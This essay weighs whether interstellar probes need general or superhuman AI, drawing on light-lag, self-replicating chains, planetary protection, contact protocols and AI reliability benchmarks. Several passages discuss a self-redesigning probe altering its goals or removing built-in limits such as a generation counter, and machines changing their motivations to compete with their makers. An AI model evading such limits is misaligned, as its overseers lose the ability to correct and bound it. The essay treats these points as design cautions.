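Terraforming can also proceed in steps. A planet's climate usually takes decades or centuries to respond, so a wait of 8.5 years is short. By the rule for growing errors, people on Earth could use simple feedback to control a change at Proxima as long as it took more than about six years to double. The Founder would have to handle anything faster, perhaps by closing the shutters of a mirror that was warming the ice. A fixed rule could do this, provided that people choose only methods that can be switched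 off, which excludes self-spreading microbes, for example.

Staging doesn't work for raising children, because nobody can pause the project for 8.5 years once a child is born. A sick child needs help within hours, and a frightened one needs it at once. Hein and Baxter describe a proposal for android parents controlled by an expert system with sophisticated language abilities, which they suspect is too optimistic. They cite a prediction by the anthropologist Ian Tattersall that children without adults would develop abnormally and die out. They also point out that nobody fully understands how children acquire the microbes that normally live in the body, some of which may come from other people.

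So a Founder that brings up the first generation needs something close to general intelligence on board, including social intelligence. Children need certain things by certain ages, and engineers can't change those ages. But mission planners can avoid this requirement by sending adults, if they can build a large enough ship, or by not founding a colony this way.

### A chain of copies

All of these answers rely on a reply from Earth, which takes longer to arrive with each generation of probes. Suppose that each of Freitas's probes flies six light-years directly away from Earth. The flight takes about 50 years and construction takes 1,000, including 500 for the factory. The *n*th probe waits 12*n* years for a reply, so every probe up to the 41st, nearly 250 light-years away, gets its reply before its factory is finished. By then about 43,000 years have passed since the first launch, and whether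 anyone on Earth is still listening is a greater worry than the delay.

Beyond 500 light-years, waiting for a reply from Earth takes longer than the whole construction. At 3,000 light-years, a question about ore takes 6,000 years to answer. Faster construction makes the distance at which replies arrive too late much shorter. If a factory could copy a probe in ten years, a reply would arrive too late even at the first stop, Barnard's Star.

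A distant probe could still get help from its parent, whose factory would be only six light-years away and might still be running. If both have the same software and stored designs, the parent can add only what it has learned at its own star. But a few places along the chain could have a much more capable computer, which would give the chain as a whole general intelligence even though most of its probes lacked it. With one of these computers every 200 light-years, no probe on the line would be more than 100 light-years from one, and a reply would take at most 200 years. Hein and Baxter consider a similar arrangement within a single star system, where a main probe does the difficult computing for simpler ones, and warn that everything then depends on the main probe.

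A chain can also accept failure, as bacteria do. Freitas suggests that a factory might last 5,000 years and launch nine probes. If each has only a one in five chance of founding another working factory, nine launches produce 1.8 factories on average, so their number tends to grow. The line might still die out through bad luck. The chance of that, q, satisfies

q = (0.8 + 0.2q)⁹

which gives about 0.22. The line therefore has a 78% chance of continuing indefinitely, although four out of five probes fail whenever the ore is wrong or something breaks. It would leave a lot of wreckage, and it would never learn to use the systems that defeated it. But if the aim is only to spread, numbers can replace judgment.

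Spreading isn't much use to the builders if the copies stop doing what they were built for. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, warned in the 1982 letters that the machines would mutate, might change their motivations and could compete with their makers for raw materials. Tipler later answered that we can't control our biological descendants either, and that we should regard intelligent probes as our "mind children". His answer doesn't help anyone who wants the probe to keep to a rule.

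For a probe that only follows its design, ordinary copying errors are a small problem. Suppose each stored bit has a one in a billion chance of going wrong in a generation. A single memory unit would then collect about 9,000 errors. If the computers take a majority vote among three units, a wrong bit survives only when two units have the same error, and the expected number of wrong bits is

3 × (10⁻⁹)² × 9 × 10¹² = 0.000027

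or about one in 37,000 generations. Freitas estimates that significant evolution through such errors would take a billion years, a hundred times longer than exploring the Galaxy.

A probe that redesigns itself changes much faster than one that only copies itself. If every generation adapts its engine, refineries and software to local conditions, the fortieth may have little in common with the first, and nobody on Earth will have approved the changes. A vote among memory units can't correct deliberate changes. A Gödel machine could even change its own goals. The ability to redesign itself would help a probe process unfamiliar ore, but it could also let the probe remove a limit on where it may go.

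Benford suggested keeping the machines within a few hundred parsecs of home, or roughly 1,000 light-years. Builders could enforce a limit with a counter in the stored design that falls by one with each generation and prevents any launch at zero. This takes no intelligence, but the probe's designing program must be unable to alter the counter. If the counter starts at ten, every copy stays within 60 light-years of home. The longest wait for an answer is then 120 years, which is usually acceptable for a factory that takes 500 years to build. Builders who want the chain to continue forever and adapt to whatever it meets need general intelligence at or near each new star, and they will have no way to correct what it becomes.

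## Would meeting life or another civilisation require it?

Contact with another civilisation would be the hardest case for bounded autonomy, which works best when engineers have seen something similar before. A factory that runs short of molybdenum can usually wait twelve years for advice, because the ore won't change in the meantime. Another civilisation might answer the probe, approach it or attack it within hours, so the probe might have to act before advice could arrive. Nobody could have tested its response on a real case, and a mistake could harm people on Earth as well as whoever lives at the target.

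Microbes are a much easier case, because they don't react to the probe's arrival and people already have rules for them.

### Possible microbes

Space agencies try to keep Earth's microbes off other worlds. The current guidelines from the international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR, 2026) are voluntary and cover only the Solar System. They would still suit an interstellar probe, because they don't require anyone to recognise alien life. They depend on whether organisms from Earth could grow at the target, and no known organism from Earth multiplies below −28°C.

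A team that wants to orbit an icy moon must show that the chance of putting a living organism anywhere warmer than that within 1,000 years is below one in 10,000. Suppose the orbiter has a 1% chance of crashing, the debris has a 10% chance of reaching a warm place, and an organism has a 5% chance of surviving all this. The chance of contamination is then

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000, which is low enough. People can work out much of this before launch, including how many microbes the probe carries and how many would survive the cruise. The probe would add its own measurements, such as the temperature of the ground. If it couldn't measure something important, it could follow COSPAR's default for icy worlds, which is to apply the stricter rules until somebody shows that milder ones are enough.

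In *The Ethics of Unintended Consequences*, the former diplomat Michaud (2013) suggests extending such rules to interstellar probes, which would then not land on a planet suspected of having life or enter its atmosphere. At Proxima, a probe would wait in orbit for permission to land for less than 10 years, under 1% of the 1,000 years for which COSPAR protects icy worlds.

Michaud also asks whether a probe would recognise life very different from ours. It might not, but it could still follow an instruction not to land on any world where people haven't ruled out life.

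COSPAR also has a fixed rule for samples on their way to Earth. If the container may be leaking and nobody can sterilise the contents, the mission must abandon the sample, and the spacecraft carrying it must not return. A probe that travels on to another star could follow the same rule without knowing what was in the container.

COSPAR's stated aims, though, are to protect the Earth and the scientific study of life's origins, not alien organisms for their own sake. On a world at −100°C, a lander would pass the temperature test even if its heat killed something living there. Builders who want to prevent that have to write a separate rule.

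### Bracewell's messenger

The best-known plan for a probe that talks concerns one that another civilisation might have sent to us. In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, Bracewell (1960) imagined an advanced society placing a probe in orbit around each of about 1,000 stars. Each probe would run on starlight and listen for radio signals.

When the probe detected our signals, it would repeat them, which would guarantee a frequency that we used and that could pass through our atmosphere. We would hear echoes, delayed by seconds or minutes, and repeat them to show that we had noticed. The probe would then test the sensitivity and bandwidth of our receivers and begin its message, perhaps with a television picture of a constellation. It would periodically request a response to check that it hadn't set below our horizon.

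A fixed programme could do all of this, and attracting attention is even simpler. In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026), Tipler proposed that a probe could build a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across.

Conversation is much harder. Bracewell suggested that, once contact had been made, we could teach the probe our language with a pictorial dictionary. He thought this would present no problems, which seems far too confident. Even mathematics might not be common ground. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought it would be, but according to Centauri Dreams, the Soviet mathematician A. V. Gladkii disputed this.

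Hein and Baxter write that Bracewell gave his probes at least human-level intelligence, but his 1960 paper mentions only "a complex computer" that could converse with us. In a 1975 book, which Hein and Baxter also cite, Bracewell imagined that a probe with a computer the size of a human head might write poetry or discuss philosophy. That sounds like a human-level mind but, like Tipler's account of his constructor, it doesn't establish the minimum intelligence a probe would need.

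Light lag does give Bracewell a good reason to have a probe do the talking near the other civilisation. He estimated that if the Galaxy had ten million advanced societies, the nearest would be about 100 light-years away, and one question and answer by radio would take 200 years. If it had only 1,000, the nearest would be about 2,000 light-years away and an average society would last 500 years, so most would be gone long before a reply arrived.

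But a probe can deliver information without holding a conversation. It could transmit its whole library, with pictures to explain the words, and leave whoever received it to work out the meaning. The Pioneer and Voyager spacecraft carry messages on the same principle.

### The Ambassador

Hein and Baxter's Ambassador would also act on humanity's behalf. At each step it would update its model of the other party and choose whether to observe, make contact, send a message, withdraw or destroy itself. It would have orders not to harm the other civilisation or endanger humanity, for example by revealing where Earth is. It might have to disguise its route. If the other civilisation had rival factions, it might also have to choose one organisation to speak through, as Bracewell suggested.

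Hein and Baxter describe the encounter as a game in which each side has a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much that side wants them. Because two such functions are very unlikely to be identical, Hein and Baxter conclude that a meeting between one probe and one alien must be competitive. This follows only because they define any two different sets of aims as competing, but two sides with different aims can both gain, as a buyer and a seller can from a sale.

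They want people to debate and agree on a contact protocol before launch. Baxter (2013), in another *Project Icarus* paper, had already called for one, arguing that contact is unlikely but would matter enormously. Such a protocol can set the Ambassador's limits but can't script its replies. Answering unexpected questions from an unfamiliar mind is about as open-ended as a task can be, so a probe that really converses needs general intelligence of the kind human linguists and diplomats have.

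### The argument from Löb's theorem

Hein and Baxter also argue that an Ambassador could never prove a more advanced alien AI safe, even if the probe had the alien's entire code, as it might if the alien sent a program as a signal. They rely on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that can prove statements about arithmetic and about their own proofs. For any statement X, if such a system can prove the statement "if this system can prove X, then X is true", it can also prove X.

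Let X be "1 = 2". L(X) then means only that the system will never prove that 1 = 2. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved L(X) could also prove that 1 = 2. A reliable system therefore can't prove even this much about its own reliability, although L(X) is true. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) draws the general lesson that a proof system can prove that it is reliable about a statement only when it "already knows the answer".

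Hein and Baxter apply the theorem like this:

1. Let X be "the alien program is safe", and let the system be the probe's AI.
2. By Löb's theorem, if the AI could prove L(X), it could prove X.
3. The AI is worse at deduction than the alien program, so it can't prove X.
4. It therefore can't prove L(X).
5. So whatever the probe does, it can't prove that the alien will react safely.

The important conclusion comes in step 3, which doesn't use Löb's theorem. Hein and Baxter simply assume that a checker must be at least as powerful as the program it checks. The theorem adds only step 4, which concerns whether the AI can confirm that its own proofs are sound and adds nothing about the alien.

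The assumption in step 3 is also false as a general rule, because how hard a program is to check depends on how it is built as well as on how sophisticated it is. Suppose an alien program spends a century on mathematics that no human could follow, then erases the result and prints a zero. If it contains no other instruction that produces output, a simple checker can prove that it will never print anything else.

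A different theorem does limit such checks. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its output has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This limit applies however powerful the checker is, so a more intelligent Ambassador would face it too.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Patrick LaVictoire, whose work Hein and Baxter cite. Löb's theorem matters there because an algorithm has to reason about its own output. An AI replacing itself with an improved version, for instance, may have to trust proofs that the new version will find by the same methods. Meeting an alien is a different problem, because the alien might not use the probe's methods or act on proofs at all.

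Even for self-improving machines, the obstacle may be avoidable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents logics of knowledge and belief that avoid it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* says it is plausible that a system that estimates instead of proving could trust itself. According to the wiki entry *Löb's theorem*, the problem became much less important to researchers after the Garrabrant inductor was invented, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements.

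### Is proof the right standard?

Hein and Baxter defend the use of proof by pointing out that engineers use it to verify programs that must meet strict safety standards. But those engineers have the code and a definition of safe behaviour, and a probe would probably have neither. When people meet, they look at the evidence and limit what they could lose, without first proving each other safe. Hein and Baxter also accept that an encounter might end well without a proof, perhaps through empathy.

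A probe can limit its losses without understanding the other party. If it receives a program, it can store the program without running it, much as COSPAR would keep an alien organism in a sealed container. If its memory holds no map of the way home, even a far more intelligent alien can't find one there. (The alien might still work it out from the probe's path or from the direction of its radio beam.)

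Even if Hein and Baxter are right that a probe is safe only if it can out-reason whatever it meets, builders still wouldn't know how intelligent to make it. In Bracewell's more crowded Galaxy, an average society lasts five million years, so at any time only about one in 5,000 would be less than 1,000 years past our own stage. A machine somewhat better than the best humans would be nearly as outmatched by the rest as a human-level machine. The argument is a better reason to avoid relying on a probe's ability to out-reason others than to send a superhuman probe.

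### A policy of silence

People who search for alien signals from Earth already have a cautious policy. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) replaced the 2010 version on 1 June. It covers signals and artefacts, but not alien life in general or messages sent before anyone has been detected. It was written for scientists, but its main principles are easy to turn into orders for a probe. The last two rows of the table go beyond the declaration.

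| Principle | Possible order for a probe | What the probe needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the evidence independently | Check it with a second instrument or a sub-probe | Pattern recognition |
| Report a confirmed discovery promptly | Send the raw measurements home before anything else | A fixed priority |
| Keep the data in at least two places | Store copies on two craft | Spare memory |
| Send no reply until international consultations are over | Transmit only to Earth | A lock on the transmitter |
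| Keep away | Don't enter the atmosphere or land | Navigation |
| Withdraw | Move to a more distant orbit if anything comes near | Tracking and fuel |

The academy doesn't oblige scientists to disclose a possible detection until they have confirmed it. That principle needs changing for a probe, which should send doubtful evidence to Earth at once because people there can examine it better and a false alarm does little harm.

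The policy works well if the other civilisation hasn't noticed the probe or takes no interest in it. The probe can then watch for decades while people at home decide what to do. Michaud cites similar advice from Stephen Dole and Isaac Asimov, who wanted prolonged study before anyone chose between open contact and leaving without a trace.

Keeping the probe off every world that may have life can work even when the probe doesn't realise that anyone is there. Michaud points out that a society without radio or industrial pollution might go unrecognised. The probe would still stay away from it, and somebody on Earth may spot its fields in the pictures.

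The rules can conflict, however. A report to Earth may reveal where Earth is, so a probe may be unable both to warn its makers about a dangerous civilisation and to keep them hidden. People have to choose between these aims before launch. *The International Academy of Astronautics Adopts Updated Declaration of Principles* (2026) describes replying to aliens as a decision for all of humanity, and a choice that might expose Earth seems to need equally wide agreement.

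### When somebody approaches

Suppose an unknown craft a million kilometres away is heading for the probe at ten kilometres a second. It will arrive in about 28 hours, but an answer from Earth would take about eight and a half years. The probe's rule is to withdraw, but it may not have enough fuel to escape. Starting the engine could also make the situation worse, because the exhaust of a large fusion engine would endanger anyone behind it. If the probe destroyed itself instead, that might look like an attack.

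Staying silent is also risky. Anyone with a telescope would probably see a probe brake into orbit with such an engine. Michaud imagines that the inhabitants might suddenly feel vulnerable and wonder whether the probe is the first of many in a plan to colonise them. If it then ignores their signals, they may conclude that it is hostile. Nobody knows how likely that is, and even a more intelligent probe couldn't work it out without evidence about these particular beings, such as how they treat strangers.

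A machine with general intelligence could look for that evidence. After listening to their broadcasts for several years, it might know enough of a language to explain itself when the craft arrived. If an explanation caused alarm, it could notice and try another. No list of rules could do this well, so step 4 of the argument from delay to general intelligence is convincing for a probe that has to deal with a party that won't wait.

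A probe that only has to survive the meeting could manage with less judgment. People could prepare a holding message in pictures to explain that the probe only observes and that its makers will answer later. Bracewell's echo is simpler still, because the probe just repeats a signal to show that it has received it, which requires no knowledge of the language. Either response would break the academy's rule against replying unless the international consultations approved it before launch. The probe's orders should also forbid it to make agreements, because Captain Elliot's bargain over Hong Kong showed how far an envoy can commit a government that has no chance to object.

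The inhabitants may not understand or believe the message. If the probe were 1,000 light-years from home, they would also have to wait 2,000 years for its makers' answer.

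## Where would judgment have to be better than human?

A good human diplomat could learn an alien language and explain what the probe is for, but step 5 of the argument requires judgment better than that of any human expert or team. Someone might argue that the probe needs such judgment because it replaces hundreds of specialists, has to act faster than people can, gets no help for centuries, manages something no human has mastered, or faces a cleverer opponent.

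### One machine in place of hundreds of people

A planetary mission employs navigators, geologists, radio engineers, programmers and many others. No person has mastered all these jobs, so a single mind that could do them all would be superhuman in breadth. But the mission only needs the answers its staff would have given, and a set of human-level programs, each expert in one field, could also provide them. If the programs take turns, the probe needs storage for all of them but only enough computing power to run one or two at a time. Something must also weigh their advice, because a repair that helps the radio may drain the battery. A chief engineer does this on human teams, so it doesn't require superhuman ability either.

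AI models in 2026 know a great deal but are less good at finishing long jobs. The research organisation METR measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*). The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

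Voyager 1's repair in 2023–24 might have taken 10,000 hours of work, which is 370 times as long as 27 hours, or about 8.5 doublings. If the trend continued, models would reach tasks of that length in about two and a half years, long before anyone could launch an interstellar probe.

The starting point of this extrapolation is uncertain. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the 27-hour starting point could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis. But one tenfold increase in the horizon may be harder than another. In *On the estimation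 and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Success half the time is also a poor standard for repairing a spacecraft. In 2025 the model GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The gap may be wider in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation from benchmarks with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026 the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so their figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. These may be too low, since real work may include tasks that nobody could have finished, but repairing a broken probe would be more like real work than like a benchmark.

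AI agents' performance also varies greatly between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Without help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which is rather like watching a spacecraft for faults, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

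AI models do worst on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A probe on its own would face many such questions, such as which of two puzzling landscapes to use the last of its fuel on. Current models can't replace the whole staff of a mission because they don't match human judgment on these questions.

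### Faster than any person

Most urgent tasks on a spacecraft are narrow, and simple machines already do them faster than people. A few could be both broad and urgent. Suppose the engine fails during braking in a way nobody foresaw, and the probe will overshoot its target in one day unless the engine is restarted. A team of engineers would need 30 days to find a way to restart it.

Running many copies of a human-level program would help only with work that the copies can share. If 80% of the job can be split among copies and 20% has to happen in sequence, even an unlimited number of copies would need six days. To finish in one day, the probe needs a program that works at least six times as fast as the engineers. The program's decision would be no better than theirs, so the probe needs superhuman speed rather than superhuman judgment as defined here. Running the same program on a faster computer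 may be enough.

Mission planners could also give the probe more time. If it starts braking early enough to tolerate a ten-day interruption, the copies can finish at ordinary human speed. People at home could spend the decades of the cruise simulating engine failures on an identical engine and sending the probe the solutions. That wouldn't cover every failure, but it would leave fewer for the probe to solve in a hurry.

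J. de Curtò and colleagues tested how well language models make quick decisions about spacecraft faults in *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*. They wrote ten problems based on their own calculations for seven missions, most of them in space. Each model received the signal delay, the time available, a numerical description of the problem and a fixed list of actions. It had to choose one action and state its confidence. Three models answered each problem three times at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 180 answers.

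| Model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% |
| Qwen3-A22B | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% |
| Always choosing the most cautious action | 0% |

These scores come from the less random setting, with a majority vote among the three answers to each problem. The 80% is eight problems out of ten, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Caution scored 0% because de Curtò and colleagues included no problem in which the cautious action was right, but on a real spacecraft safe mode is often the right choice.

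The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. In one problem, the clocks in a swarm of tiny probes near Jupiter had drifted. Correcting them would take eight minutes and lose more than it gained, so the right choice was to tolerate the drift. Llama and Qwen both chose to correct the clocks immediately, with a stated confidence of 0.92. De Curtò and colleagues blame a lack of operational knowledge and suggest giving the models tables of mission data, a fix that would require better stored information rather than greater intelligence. In another problem, DeepSeek kept a buoy on Titan doing all its science although the buoy had 10% too little power.

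The models' confidence averaged 0.84 for correct decisions and 0.82 for wrong ones, so a probe couldn't use it to decide when to switch to a safer fallback. No people took the test, so its results don't show whether the models were better or worse than a flight controller. All three models were also well behind the best models of late 2026.

The models took 1.96 seconds on average to answer, which de Curtò and colleagues consider fast enough for a computer hardened against radiation. But the models ran on a commercial cloud service, and the experiment didn't test how long they would take on a computer that could survive a flight to another star.

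### Centuries without help

On Earth, colleagues often catch an engineer's mistakes before they do any harm. If an engineer is right 97.8% of the time and colleagues catch 95% of the mistakes, only about one decision in 900 still goes wrong. A probe working alone has no one to catch its mistakes, so they accumulate. The table shows the chance of getting every decision right, if mistakes are independent.

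| Chance of getting one decision right | 10 decisions | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.8% | 80% | 11% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Consistency matters more on a probe than almost anywhere else. A model that is usually brilliant can be very useful to a person who discards its bad answers, but a probe would act on them.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently AI models answer questions that most people find easy. For one question, a model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would be right all sixteen times if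 it tried each of the four variants in a group four times.

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they were right on all sixteen tries only 86% of the time on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% on a single try to 92.4% on all sixteen. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind it on single tries but 29.4 points behind on all sixteen. These figures probably overstate how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong.

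If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been random, it would have got all sixteen right only 70% of the time. It did better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong, so asking it again would seldom correct them. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed every time, and half from occasional mistakes.

Engineers often guard against slips by having three computers vote. If three systems are each right 97.8% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is wrong only 0.14% of the time. But if all three share half of their mistakes, the majority is wrong about 1.1% of the time, so voting only halves the error rate of a single system. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed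 the same one, while few failed the other three. In the clock problem, too, a vote among de Curtò's three models would have produced the wrong answer.

More thinking doesn't reliably help either. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. When the researchers raised the effort setting of the model Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score for sixteen right answers rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. A probe that depends on its cameras might need better vision software more than deeper reasoning.

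People make mistakes too. Working alone without tools, they answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested whether the same person could answer sixteen in a row. A probe may well need to be more consistent than any single person, and some models may already be on simple tasks. But the probe should be compared with a team whose members check each other's work, like the teams that have kept the Voyagers going for 49 years.

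Designers can also make mistakes less serious. If the probe can survive nine out of ten mistakes by undoing them or returning to a safe state, a system that is right 97.8% of the time has an 80% chance of getting through 100 decisions without a fatal one. Without those precautions, it would need to be right about 99.8% of the time to have the same chance. A century without help is therefore a good reason to require very high reliability, but not necessarily deep insight.

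### Tasks that no human has mastered

Some missions would be too hard even for a human team at the destination. Hein and Baxter write that designing a living ecosystem for a space colony and adjusting it to local conditions would be a challenge for human engineers. Terraforming a planet would be much harder. If no team of people could learn to do it, and a superhuman machine could, the mission would need superhuman judgment.

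Even so, the signal delay wouldn't be the reason a probe needed superhuman judgment. Terraforming Mars would require the same machine, and a reply from Earth takes only minutes to get there. Hein and Baxter also insist that engineers test a probe's AI before launch, and they suggest building habitats in the Solar System as one of the tests. If a machine had built ecosystems there, a later probe might be able to follow the records of what worked and adapt the method to a new place, without being able to invent it.

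Greater intelligence may also not help with predicting an unstable system. Suppose small errors in a forecast of a planet's weather double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a useful forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days. A machine with a perfect model of the weather but the same instruments would still be limited by the precision of its measurements. It would do better to keep measuring and correcting, or to choose an enclosed habitat.

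Mission planners can also choose a less demanding goal. A probe that can't safely terraform a planet might still build a sealed habitat in orbit, and one that can't do that might still map the planet. Planners have to accept whatever level of intelligence terraforming turns out to require only if they insist on terraforming.

Dealing with a cleverer opponent would be another task that no human has mastered, but nobody can say how much intelligence a probe would need against an alien mind. A less intelligent probe that carried no secrets would at least lose less if it were outwitted.

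### Knowing best and having the right to decide

Competence is the ability to work out what will happen and how to bring about a given result, while authority is permission to choose the result. A doctor may know better than a patient which operation is most likely to succeed, but still needs the patient's consent. Similarly, a probe could be far better than people at predicting the effects of its actions and still not know which effects its senders would prefer.

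Hein and Baxter discuss a hard case in which machines would raise colonists from embryos. The machines could presumably teach the children a particular set of values, such as religious or libertarian ones, and Hein and Baxter ask whether that would be right. Teaching them less isn't neutral either, because their strange childhood would then influence them more. A superhuman machine might accurately predict what kind of society each upbringing would produce, but that wouldn't settle which society the senders wanted or whether they had any right to choose for the children.

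Even a very intelligent probe can't always work out what its senders would want. Suppose it finds simple life on the planet where it was going to build a colony, and its orders don't cover this. If people at home heard the facts, there is a 60% chance they would vote to protect the planet rather than build. If nothing the probe knows could help it predict the vote better than that, its best guess is "protect", which has a 40% chance of being wrong however intelligent the probe is.

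Knowing more about its senders might help a probe guess their wishes, but its knowledge of them is always out of date, and after three centuries it would be guessing the wishes of their descendants. Even a correct guess wouldn't give the probe permission to act, since people may care about making the decision themselves. In the delegation model, more intelligence reduces the probe's errors but doesn't bring its aims closer to those of its senders.

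So the senders have to decide before launch which decisions the probe may make by itself, and how much they trust it with cases they haven't thought of. They could give a brilliant machine very little authority, much as Hein and Baxter do with their Philosopher, which has to stay within limits such as protecting other worlds from contamination. They could also let a simple machine take any irreversible action, though that would be unwise. For the planet with life, the simplest solution is to order the probe to leave it alone until an answer arrives, which it can do without knowing how the vote will go.

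### How much would the computer weigh?

Hein and Baxter's estimate of a 260-tonne AI payload starts from the figure of 10²⁰ operations a second for a human brain. They take the performance of an existing supercomputer, 2.5 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per kilogram, and assume that computers will improve by a factor of 100,000 by 2050. The mass of the processors is then

10²⁰ / (2.5 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁵) = 40,000 kilograms

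or 40 tonnes. They assume that these processors use about 100 megawatts. At one kilowatt per kilogram, the solar cells weigh 100 tonnes, and so do the radiators that get rid of the heat. Other equipment adds 20 tonnes, half the mass of the processors.

Most of the total depends on the power, which is very uncertain. Hein and Baxter give a range from 1 megawatt to 100 gigawatts for running a brain-sized computation on present or near-future hardware. With the rest of their assumptions unchanged, the total varies like this:

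| Power | Solar cells and radiators | Whole payload |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 2 tonnes | 62 tonnes |
| 100 megawatts | 200 tonnes | 260 tonnes |
| 100 gigawatts | 200,000 tonnes | about 200,000 tonnes |

Hardware already on sale supports the middle row. By its maker's figures, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 AI chips announced in 2024, weighs about 1.36 tonnes and uses about 120 kilowatts. It performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ of the 16-bit operations that AI models commonly use. About 560 cabinets would therefore reach 10²⁰ operations a second. They would use 67 megawatts, less than Hein and Baxter assume for 2050, but would weigh about 760 tonnes, 19 times as much as the 40 tonnes they allow. Closing that gap by 2050 would take just over four doublings in performance per kilogram. (Supercomputer ratings normally count more precise 64-bit operations, at which the cabinet is much slower.)

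The cabinet wouldn't survive an interstellar flight, though. Hein and Baxter note that spacecraft computers perform about a hundred times worse than computers on the ground, but they base their mass estimate on a ground supercomputer without applying this penalty. If the penalty still held in 2050, the processors would weigh 4,000 tonnes instead of 40. Designers might avoid most of the increase by using shielding and spare chips, though these would also add mass.

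Powering a probe would be difficult at Proxima, the nearest star. Proxima gives off less than 0.2% as much light as the Sun, so a probe would have to orbit about 25 times closer to it than the Earth is to the Sun to receive as much light as the Earth does. Proxima also has frequent flares.

A more basic question is whether a probe needs a computer as powerful as a brain at all. In the 2016 paper that first gave the estimate, Hein assumes that the AI needs about as much computing power as a brain, and adds that its exact capabilities are "not very important at this point". The estimate shows what such a computer might weigh if someone wanted to send one, but it isn't based on a list of the probe's tasks.

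Current AI models need far less computing power. Llama-3.3-70B, the best model in the anomaly test, has 70 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and performs roughly two operations with each of them for every word or part of a word it writes. If it writes 20 of these a second, it performs 2.8 trillion operations a second, about one 36-millionth of Hein and Baxter's figure for a brain. It needs about 140 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes 16 bits. The strongest models of 2026 presumably need much more, but even this older one shows that a program can give useful advice about faults without anything like a 260-tonne payload.

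### Available or necessary?

Hein and Baxter point out that the first human-level AI and the first interstellar launch are both forecast for around the middle of the century. If those forecasts are right, builders will be able to send such an AI, and they may well want to. But the shared timing doesn't mean that the probe needs one.

Hein lists durability and low mass as the advantages of an advanced AI over a human crew. Hein assumes that transporting one person takes 100 tonnes, and expects an AI of equal ability to become lighter than that between 2050 and 2060. This is a good argument for sending a machine in place of a person, but it doesn't compare the advanced machine with a simpler one.

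Computers also keep getting lighter, which gives builders a reason to delay the launch. Hein calls this the "waiting paradox". If performance per kilogram doubles every two years, processors that would weigh 40 tonnes in 2050 would weigh 39 kilograms in 2070. At that weight, people might include a superhuman AI as a precaution, whether or not the mission required it.

To show that a mission needs superhuman judgment, someone would have to define success and then show that no simpler design can achieve it. One alternative is to send two simpler probes. Suppose a probe without the large computer has a 60% chance of success, and leaving the computer out saves enough mass for another probe like it. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. A single probe with superhuman judgment would have to succeed more than 84% of the time to be the better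 choice, and even then the mission could succeed without it.

A second probe is much less useful if each has almost no chance of success. If a simple machine has a 1% chance of raising healthy children, sending two raises the chance that at least one succeeds to only about 2%. That mission needs a more capable mind, but not a superhuman one, since human parents can raise healthy children.
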